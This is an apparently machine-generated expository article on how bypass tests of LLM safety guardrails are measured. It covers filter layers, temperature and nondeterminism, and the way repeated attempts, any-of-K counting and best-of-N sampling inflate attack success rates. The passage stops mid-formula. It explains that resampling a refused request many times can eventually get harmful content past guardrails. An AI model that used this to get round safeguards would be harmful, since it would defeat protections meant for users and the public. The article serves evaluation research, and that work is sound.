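# Reproducibility and Configuration Sensitivity in Bypass Tests of LLM Safety Guardrails

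## What does a bypass test of a safety guardrail measure?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies that offer these models to the public do not want them to explain how to build a weapon or stalk a former partner, so they add guardrails. A guardrail is any part of a deployed system meant to stop harmful output: the refusals the developer trained into the model, the standing instructions the operator gives it, and separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. In a bypass test, the tester tries to get past these guardrails by sending requests the system should refuse, usually in some disguise, and counts how often harmful content comes back. Researchers call a disguise that works a jailbreak and the resulting figure the attack success rate (ASR).

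An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the guardrail and the test. Following a request through the system shows why.

### The layers a request passes through

An input filter usually checks a request first. This filter is often a guard classifier, a separate model that reads text and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. According to the documentation for Amazon Web Services' guardrail product, the service checks the input against the customer's policies, and if the input fails a check, the service sends the user a preset message and discards the model's work.

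A request that passes the input filter goes to the target model (the language model behind the filters) along with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions on what role to play and what to avoid. The model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. If it answers, an output filter can inspect the answer before the user gets it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system of this kind, which runs both the prompt and the reply through classification models, and warns that differences in application design may affect the filtering.

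What a guard classifier blocks depends on the definition its makers gave it. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters whose makers specified in ordinary language which categories of content to permit and which to restrict. In newer systems, the layers also no longer follow a clear order. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that judge a reply together with the conversation around it. It also describes probes that read the target model's internal activations, which makes it hard to tell the filter apart from the model.

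A single rate does not show which layer stopped the harmful prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, kept separate counts for the layers. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a question set by the developer, here whether a text is harmful. They put Jev in front of a small target model and sent 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones. Without a filter, the target model answered 527 of the 720 (73.2%). With Jev blocking at the input, the system answered 17 (2.4%), but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27.

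In another arrangement, Jev let doubtful prompts through and checked the answers instead. Of the 720 harmful prompts, the input filter blocked 661, the target model refused 12, the output filter blocked 7, and 40 got an answer. This low answer rate, 5.6%, is due almost entirely to the input filter and is not a measure of the target model. The prompts were not disguised, so the study provides little evidence about a determined attacker. An answer to a harmful prompt is also not necessarily harmful. When a coauthor read 40 of the answers that the unfiltered model had given to harmful prompts, 6 turned out to be safe.

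Many published tests leave out the filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, object to this practice and propose counting an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the reply passes the output filter, and the reply is harmful. One attack they tested succeeded on 99% of requests against the bare Mistral-7B model, but on average across six filters, only 4% of its attempts escaped detection at both stages. A second attack succeeded on 67% of requests against the same bare model, and 31% of its attempts escaped detection. Escaping detection is only part of success, since the reply must also be harmful. Still, testing the model alone would make the first attack look like the greater threat, even though the filters caught it more often.

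### How the model picks its words

Several settings of the target model recur throughout the subject. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and sampling means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature controls how random the draw is, and raising it gives less likely tokens a greater chance of being drawn. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator and determines the series of draws. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the system prompt and the conversation so far.

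A tester can remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that most research on LLM robustness uses it, while practical chatbots sample. They think this mismatch makes models look safer than they are, since a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still produce harmful content fairly often when it samples.

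### The parts of a test

A bypass test sends a model a set of requests, each stating one harmful goal. The tester may disguise each request by applying a transformation. The test's configuration consists of the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, context, input channel and filters. The tester also chooses the number of attempts per request, with each attempt producing one response. A judge (a person, a rule or another model) classifies each response as a success or a failure, and a counting rule combines these verdicts into one rate.

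In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a test that clearly shows all of these parts. They applied eight jailbreak methods to 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used the undisguised requests as a baseline. For two of their three target models, they set the temperature to 0.8, the context length to 2,048 tokens and the seed to 0, along with several finer sampling settings. They collected one response per request for some methods and up to 25 for another. Three judges then assessed the responses. They could have changed any of these choices without changing the guardrails.

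Bypass tests usually give too little attention to the baseline, which is the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is built around that baseline. It sends 264 requests in eleven categories of harm to eight systems, both plain and disguised. The attacker can write a single prompt and read the reply, but has no access to the system prompt or the model's internals. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% on the disguised ones, and the difference of 7.57 percentage points measures what the disguises added.

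Even so, three of the eight systems gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons: the systems may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised text, they may refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, whatever it contains, or the judge may have erred. The rate of unsafe responses alone doesn't show which of these apply.

### From many responses to one rate

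The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. In most published work it is the share of *requests* that succeed, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. For n requests:

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here sᵢ is 1 if request i succeeded under the counting rule and 0 otherwise. The rule combines all attempts at a request into one result.

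Suppose a tester sends 50 requests and collects four responses to each, 200 in all. The judge marks 30 responses as harmful, and these 30 fall on 12 of the requests. Three requests produced harmful content all four times, and nine produced it twice. On the first attempt alone, eight requests succeeded. The same 200 responses then support several rates:

| What the tester counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
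| Harmful responses among all responses | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Requests that succeeded on the first attempt (one-attempt rate) | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Requests with at least one success in four (any-of-4 rate) | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| Requests with four successes in four (all-of-4 rate) | 3 of 50 | 6% |

None of these is a mistake. But a reader who meets "24%" in one paper and "6%" in another could easily conclude that the second guardrail is four times as good. Nor can the reader convert one figure into another without the underlying records. Had the 30 harmful responses fallen on 30 different requests, the share of responses would still be 15%, and the any-of-4 rate would be 60%. The MLCommons percentages above are shares of responses, so they do not belong beside an any-of-K rate from another study. (How fast that rate climbs with the number of attempts is a subject of its own.)

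### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, in a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, offer the most careful account of when two such rates can be compared. Suppose a team tries two jailbreaks on one system and gets 65% for the new one and 40% for the old. These rates are enough to show that the new jailbreak scored higher on the responses the team collected. But the team wants to claim that the new jailbreak is *better*, which also covers requests that nobody has sent yet. For that claim, the rates are only evidence about what statisticians call the estimand, the quantity in the world that a measured rate is meant to estimate.

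On their account, an estimand for a bypass test needs three things:

- success criteria, which state exactly what makes a response harmful;
- a distribution of requests, meaning the wider population that the requests in the test stand for;
- conditions, which cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and with what resources.

The counting rule then determines exactly which quantity the test estimates. The judge approximates the success criteria, often poorly, and the 50 requests stand in for the population.

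They explain comparability with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. That is at least a sensible comparison. If the researchers had followed the new-treatment patients for only two years, no medical journal would accept a comparison with the three-year survival rate for standard care. Recruiting ten thousand more patients would not help, because the two rates estimate different things.

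Bypass tests regularly compare the success rates of methods that were allowed different numbers of responses per request. For example, a 2023 study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but its own method had 392 responses per request in which to find a success, while the rival had one.

Comparing rates requires comparable estimands, and each rate must also be a valid measurement of its estimand. Judges that err more often on one system than on another threaten that validity. The requests can threaten it too, and people check them less. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, from a large published evaluation, with the usage policy they were supposed to violate. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine. A high ASR on that set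 is weak evidence of an unsafe model. Chouldechova and colleagues also doubt comparisons between categories of harm within one test, because nobody has checked that the requests in each category are equally hard to refuse.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using an identical test procedure everywhere is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparable results. If a developer trains a new model version on the benchmark's own requests, the same test no longer measures what it did before. Conversely, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, under one shared definition of toxic speech.

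The group's 2024 workshop paper, *Red Teaming*, held that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems, but the 2025 version states conditions under which comparison is sound. Beyer and colleagues, who are critical of current practice, note the opposing argument that small, imperfect tests can still reveal a large enough effect, and that machine learning has often advanced on flawed metrics. That argument seems right for large effects but helps little with small ones. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%, which does not account for uncertainty about the judge or the choice of requests.

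Some testing does not have to meet these demands because it makes no claim about frequency. Much red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is done only to find examples. One harmful response proves that the system can produce it, and developers can learn a lot from how it came about. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof". It does not require a failure rate, and dividing the number of failures by the number of things the testers happened to try does not produce one.

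### Four questions that go under the name of reproducibility

People who ask whether a bypass result is "reproducible" may be asking any of four questions, each of which needs a separate answer.

Someone may want to know whether the same tester, with the same settings, gets the same rate again. This is repetition, and it checks for variation caused by random sampling or instability in the system. A rate can be repeatable and still be wrong, because a judge that counts every reply containing "sorry" as a refusal will make the same mistakes every time.

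Readers may want to know whether another team, working from the published description, would get the same result. That depends heavily on what the first team wrote down. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one model in several versions, each a reasonable attempt at the same experiment. The versions differed in details such as the template that formats the conversation and the model's numerical precision. Among those that kept a system prompt, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

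Sensitivity is how much the attack success rate (ASR) changes when the tester deliberately changes a setting. A large change is a finding about the system, whereas in a repetition of the same test it would be a fault in the experiment. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared variants of the same attacks across three target models. The coverage of all the tested variants together was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single variant's ASR, so a tester who reported only the best variant would have missed that much of the exposure.

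The last question is whether the guardrail is robust in general, against attacks and settings that nobody has tried. No test measures this directly. Readers must infer it from the tested cases, and the inference is only as good as the reasons for thinking the untested cases are similar. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, uses known text attacks in a single prompt and leaves out longer conversations, images and systems that use tools. A low bypass rate on it is evidence about those attacks, but the same guardrail might still fail in the third turn of a conversation.

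## Does the same test give the same answer twice?

When a tester repeats a bypass test on an unchanged system, most verdicts stay the same but some change. The overall attack success rate usually changes less than the individual verdicts do, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Temperature strongly affects how many verdicts change, but some still change when it is set to zero.

### How temperature and seed change a response

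At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. The software then turns the scores into probabilities, dividing them by the temperature first:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between scores, and a large T shrinks them.

Suppose the only possible next tokens are one that opens a refusal, with a score of 4, and one that opens an answer, with a score of 2. At a temperature of 0.3, the answer token has a probability of about 0.1%. This rises to 5% at 0.7, 12% at 1.0 and 27% at 2.0. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

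The seed then determines which token is sampled. In the example, at temperature 1.0, the model would start an answer instead of a refusal for about one seed in eight.

A single token sampled early can determine the rest of the response. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) notes that refusals open so predictably that the first few tokens usually show whether the model is refusing. As a fix for high temperatures, it proposes choosing the opening greedily and raising the temperature only if the opening doesn't look like a refusal.

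### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but it often produces different text from the same prompt because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order changes the scores very slightly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can swap the top two tokens if their scores are nearly equal. The model then generates every later token from a different text.

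Thinking Machines Lab identifies batching as the main cause of the changing order. A server processes prompts from many users together, and its low-level routines, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the service is, so one user's output can change because of other users' traffic, which that user can't see or control. A common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they arrive. The lab considers this incomplete, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result each time.

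To show the effect, the lab asked the large open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

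*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) also cites evidence that the number of GPUs, their type and the numerical precision all change greedy outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues restricted sampling to the single most likely token, which should be equivalent to greedy decoding, but their outputs still differed occasionally. They suspect that splitting the model across several GPUs was partly to blame. Fixing the seed doesn't help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random draw, while these differences come from the arithmetic.

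Engineers can now remove most of this variation, but doing so slows the model down. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with the faster of its two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, that builds on the lab's kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this mode is about 34% slower. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text in the usual way, checks it, and regenerates any tokens that fail the check. This slows only the traffic that needs determinism. Testers who run an open model can turn on such a mode, but those who rent access to a hosted model have to accept whatever the provider runs.

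Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batch size affects refusals by running the same prompts through three small models at temperature zero, with batch sizes from 1 to 32. With automated scoring, the label changed in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts, against 0.14% on ordinary test questions. But when he read 63 of the apparent changes himself, only 17 were real. In most of the others, the model had worded its refusal differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%.

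Kadadekar then reran 55 of the flagged cases. Standard kernels changed 22 labels and batch-invariant kernels changed none, which is good evidence that batching caused the changes on that setup. In a wider run over 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. The models were small, and one person did the manual review. An effect of this size would barely move most published attack success rates, but it could matter for a guardrail whose bypass rate is a fraction of a percent.

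### How often the verdict changes

Sampling has a much larger effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public collection. Larsen ran each request on each model at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature. This produced 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in all. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

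Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) measures how well the 20 labels for a request agree:

SSI = (number of responses with the most common label) / 20

The index is 1 if all 20 labels match and about one third if the three labels are spread as evenly as possible. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8. The study also reports a flip rate, the share of requests that received more than one label. A single differing label in 20 counts as a flip, so the flip rate is always at least as high as the share of unstable requests.

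Flip rates ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3, so most requests got the same label all 20 times. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests were unstable.

These figures mix the effect of temperature with the effect of the seed. Larsen separated them by looking at each temperature on its own. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
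|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Most bypass tests collect a single response per request, so Larsen also measured how often one response gets a different label from the majority. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response drawn from all 20 matched the majority label 92.5% of the time, so about 66 of the 876 requests would be mislabeled. When the majority was taken over five seeds at one temperature, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature zero to 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the test pools several temperatures.

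Larsen calls the majority label "ground truth", which is too strong a term. The single response being checked also counts toward the majority, which raises the agreement a little. The majority label can also hide how often the model complies fully, which is what a safety tester most wants to know. In 20 attempts, one request drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, so its label is "partial".

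Beyer and colleagues object to greedy decoding because most users get a model that samples. This objection still applies, so the high agreement at temperature zero does not mean that everyone should test there.

For several reasons, the headline flip rates probably overstate how often results would flip in an ordinary bypass test. One reason is that some flips come from the judge, which sometimes labels identical texts differently. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. The judge's labels differed for 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero are therefore judge noise, and the true number is probably higher, since this check works only when all five texts match. The flip rate also depends on which judge is used. Llama 3.1 8B's pooled rate is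 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B. The figures on single responses come from Llama 3.1 70B, while the table above uses Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Using three labels also adds flips that a two-label test would not record. Averaged over the four models, the pooled flip rate is 24.9%. It drops to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Most published tests use two labels, so these lower figures are better estimates of their flip rates.

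Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests (about 100) were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen doesn't say which model's labels these figures use, but no model had more than about 125 unstable requests in total, so copyright probably accounts for most of them. It is debatable whether reciting a song lyric is harmful at all, and inconsistency on that question is less alarming than inconsistency on weapons.

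All four models are small by current standards. Larsen also used only plain requests, so the data can't show whether disguised requests are less stable. They could well be, since a disguise that partly works may leave the model close to the boundary between refusing and answering.

### When the average stays flat

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, seem to contradict Larsen. They ran four jailbreak methods against five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, then replayed the finished jailbreaks at different target temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 changed the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and did not change the ranking of the attacks. They conclude that the target temperature "need not be reported", although their closing recommendations call reporting it good practice. Varying the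 target temperature during the search for a jailbreak had a similarly modest effect. The ASR changed by at most 14 points for the smaller models and tended to rise mildly with temperature, by up to 18 points, for the largest.

Eighteen points is a large difference for a reader who wants to know the rate itself and not just which attack ranks higher. The experiment was also small. Monteuuis and colleagues mention a set of ten requests, so one changed verdict moves the rate for a single seed by 10 points. (Their appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 requests, which is inconsistent with a set of ten.) With ten requests and five seeds, each rate is based on 50 runs. If the runs were independent, two rates near 50% could differ by almost 20 points through chance alone. A test of this size could easily miss a moderate effect of temperature, so "no fixed direction" is weak evidence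 that temperature has no consistent effect.

Chouldechova and colleagues collected far more data when they revisited a 2023 study that had reported much higher success rates under certain decoding settings. They asked whether the settings themselves caused the increase. They sent 100 harmful requests to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 under 49 decoding configurations, which varied the temperature and the limits on which tokens the model could sample. They collected 49 responses for each request and configuration, about 240,000 per model, so that they could estimate a separate probability of success for each request. They later added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

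For the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 across the configurations, except at the highest temperatures. But individual requests did change as the temperature rose. Many became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. A second set of 160 requests showed the same pattern. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the average does not stay flat for every model.

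A small calculation shows how an average can stay flat while the verdicts become unstable. Take 100 requests. At low temperature, 20 of them always succeed and 80 never do. At high temperature, each of the 100 succeeds with probability 0.2. The expected ASR is 20% in both cases. At low temperature, two runs of the test agree on every request. At high temperature, they disagree on 32 requests on average, because the chance that two attempts at a request give different verdicts is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. In general, if request i succeeds with probability pᵢ, two one-attempt runs disagree on this share of the n requests:

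D = (1/n) Σᵢ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Temperature can raise D a great deal without changing the ASR, because D depends on how far each pᵢ lies from 0 and 1, while the ASR depends only on the average of the pᵢ.

In Larsen's data, averaged over the four models, the flip rate across seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at 1.0. Yet the rate of full compliance was lowest at 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because the text became less coherent. Someone who looked only at compliance would call 1.0 the safest setting, although a single response at that temperature is the least reliable guide to how the model handles a request.

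Other repeated tests also suggest that averages are fairly steady. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints a note from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, which found that randomness in some of the queried models changed attack success rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 155 cases. Its overall attack success rate was relatively stable over three runs, but the number of successes varied in 14 of its 30 risk categories. With about five cases per category, one changed verdict moves a category's rate by roughly 20 percentage points.

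Monteuuis and colleagues' advice is therefore reasonable for ranking attacks with very different success rates. It is bad advice for a developer checking whether an update fixed a particular failure, because at temperature 1.0 a request that succeeded yesterday may fail today without any update. It is also unsuitable for any-of-K rates, which rose with temperature in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment even though the one-attempt rate stayed flat.

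### Hosted models and missing settings

There is much less evidence for commercial models that testers can reach only through a provider's interface. In a small check, Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, to two of Anthropic's models at temperature zero. The prompts covered facts, arithmetic, code, creative writing and reasoning. The researchers excluded jailbreaks because those would have breached the provider's terms of service. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

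Those rates compare the wording of responses, and verdicts can change at a very different rate. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B varied its wording at temperature zero on more than a quarter of the requests, but the label changed on only 5.1% of requests. The check shows that temperature zero doesn't make Sonnet 4.6 deterministic, but because it used harmless prompts, it can't show how often the model's refusals change.

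Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical text from a hosted model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of completions generated with fixed seeds through OpenAI's interface. The outputs rarely diverged, and the divergences clustered at a few token positions.

Some newer models have taken the temperature setting away from users altogether. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or the related sampling settings, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes prompts on to many companies' models. If a user sets a temperature for one of these two, the gateway ignores it without warning and the call succeeds as usual. Anthropic's own interface apparently returns an error instead, judging by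 a developer's post titled *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*

OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5. In a thread on its developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message in which the model rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. But in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that the chat version accepted the temperature setting. Forum posts are weak evidence, and providers change these rules often, so a tester should check how the exact model under test currently behaves.

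An error message at least stops the test. A gateway that silently drops the setting is worse, because a tester can send "temperature 0", get normal-looking responses, and publish a temperature the model never used.

A tester who cannot control temperature or seed can check a verdict's stability only by repeating the request. According to the GPT-5 error message, the model's temperature is fixed at 1. Single responses from Llama 3.1 8B were least reliable at that temperature, with nearly one in ten disagreeing with the majority of five. Neither Larsen nor Monteuuis and colleagues measured this disagreement rate for a large hosted model.

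## How does the number of attempts change the result?

A model that refuses a request nine times may answer it the tenth time. Some counting rules treat that as a successful attack and others as a failed one. With enough attempts, the choice of rule can move the attack success rate (ASR) for the same guardrail from almost zero to almost 100%.

### Any of K, or all of k

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, which gives the any-of-K rule:

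P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If all k attempts have to succeed, the probabilities simply multiply:

P(k successes in k attempts) = p^k

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. All ten succeed about six times in a million.

| p | One attempt | Any of 10 | All of 10 |
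|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

The any-of-K rate shows whether a persistent user can bypass the guardrail. Such a user needs the content only once, can ignore every refusal, and can have a program send the attempts. The all-of-k rate shows whether one prompt works reliably, which matters to someone who wants to share a jailbreak or build it into a tool that runs unattended. A low all-of-k rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. The request with p = 0.3 has an all-of-10 rate of practically zero, yet a user who keeps trying gets the content in about three attempts on average.

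Many attacks stop at the first success. In the experiments of Monteuuis and colleagues, for example, the repeated-sampling attack could try up to 10,000 variants of a request but stopped as soon as one passed. Early stopping saves money and leaves the any-of-K rate unchanged, but it makes cost figures easy to misread. The expected number of attempts for one request, with a limit of K, is:

E(attempts) = (1 − (1 − p)^K) / p

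If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3 and testing stops at the first success or after ten attempts, a request takes 3.2 attempts on average. If a test has 50 requests of this kind and 50 that never succeed, the successful requests take about 3 attempts on average. The average over all 100 requests is 6.6, because every failed request uses all ten attempts. Dividing the total number of attempts by the number of successes gives 13.6. A paper could report any of these as the "average number of attempts", and the lowest excludes the attempts made on failed requests.

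Early stopping also makes it impossible to calculate an all-of-k rate from the records, because a search that ends at the third attempt doesn't test whether the fourth would have worked. The successful prompt may have worked by chance. Monteuuis and colleagues describe one that worked in only 5 of 10 replays, although the method that produced it had a reported ASR of 80%.

### 392 attempts against one

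The comparison of 89% with 31% mentioned earlier comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues analyse in detail. Huang and colleagues left each request unchanged and varied the sampling settings, drawing eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge then assessed it. The rival method took 500 steps to optimise a string of text to add to each request, but drew only one response per request, using the final string.

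If a request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds about 98% of the time. The same guardrail would look almost useless under this rule and nearly perfect under the one applied to the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two figures therefore can't show which method is better. They suggest that a fairer test would have given the rival 392 attempts too, using strings from its 500 steps. The test by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier also gave some methods more attempts than others.

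The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks one in 100 harmless responses as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, then 392 harmless responses will produce at least one false success 98% of the time.

In Chouldechova and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, described earlier, higher temperatures raised the any-of-K rate but left the larger model's one-attempt rate almost unchanged. They therefore attribute the 2023 study's higher ASR to the combination of varied output and many attempts, since a small chance of success on each attempt adds up to a much larger one over 49 attempts.

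An undisguised request might do nearly as well as a jailbreak tested with many attempts if the tester repeated it as often. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this with 160 requests from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. That evaluation allowed the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request and the undisguised requests one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the undisguised requests scored 0.31, but they scored 0.83 when Chouldechova and colleagues resampled them 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

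The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. There is also some doubt about the details of the run on the 160 requests, which the paper's appendix describes as 49 responses each from the 13-billion-parameter model. Many of these requests were not really harmful, which makes a high score easier to reach, so 0.83 is not a measure of how dangerous Llama 2 is. But the jailbreaks were tested on the same easy requests, so the result is still a good reason to require that a new jailbreak beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

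Papers that name their counting rule can still mislead, because the names are not standard. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means an any-of-K rate in Chu and colleagues' evaluation, but the ASR of the single best disguise in another well-known study. If a tester has three disguises and each works on a different third of the requests, the any-of-3 rate is 100%, while the best single disguise has an ASR of 33%.

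### Requests of unequal difficulty

If each of those 160 requests had succeeded with probability 0.31 per attempt, the chance of a given request failing all 50 attempts would have been about one in a hundred million. Yet about 17% failed every time. The different judge and temperature may explain part of the gap, but some gap would be expected anyway. The any-of-K formula holds for a single request, and it fails when a tester applies it to the average of many requests with different success rates.

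The 100 requests imagined in the previous section show how misleading the average one-attempt success rate, p, can be when used to calculate results for repeated attempts. If every request succeeds with probability 0.2, the any-of-10 rate is 89% and the all-of-10 rate is practically zero. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, both rates are 20%. The one-attempt rate is 20% in either case. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, using the average p overstates the any-of-K rate and understates the all-of-K rate.

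Real sets of requests lie somewhere between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied jailbreak data for 159 requests from HarmBench, the public collection mentioned earlier, on several leading models. For each request taken alone, more attempts helped as fast as the formula predicts. The average over all requests improved much more slowly, and for most models it followed a power law:

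−log(any-of-K rate) ≈ a × K^(−b)

When the rate is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. If b is 0.4, about 40% of those requests still have not succeeded after ten times as many attempts. By contrast, for a single request with p = 0.05, going from 10 to 100 attempts cuts the chance of having no success from 60% to 0.6%.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the difference by noting that easy requests succeed early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard and each further attempt adds fewer successes. They prove that the average follows a power law only if the density of very hard requests, those near p = 0, also follows a power law. Llama 3 8B didn't fit this pattern, and its success rate rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded on it within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow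 the average down.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Few testers can afford 1,000 attempts at every request, but an attacker might make them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the result from a much smaller test. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β:

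density of p ∝ p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

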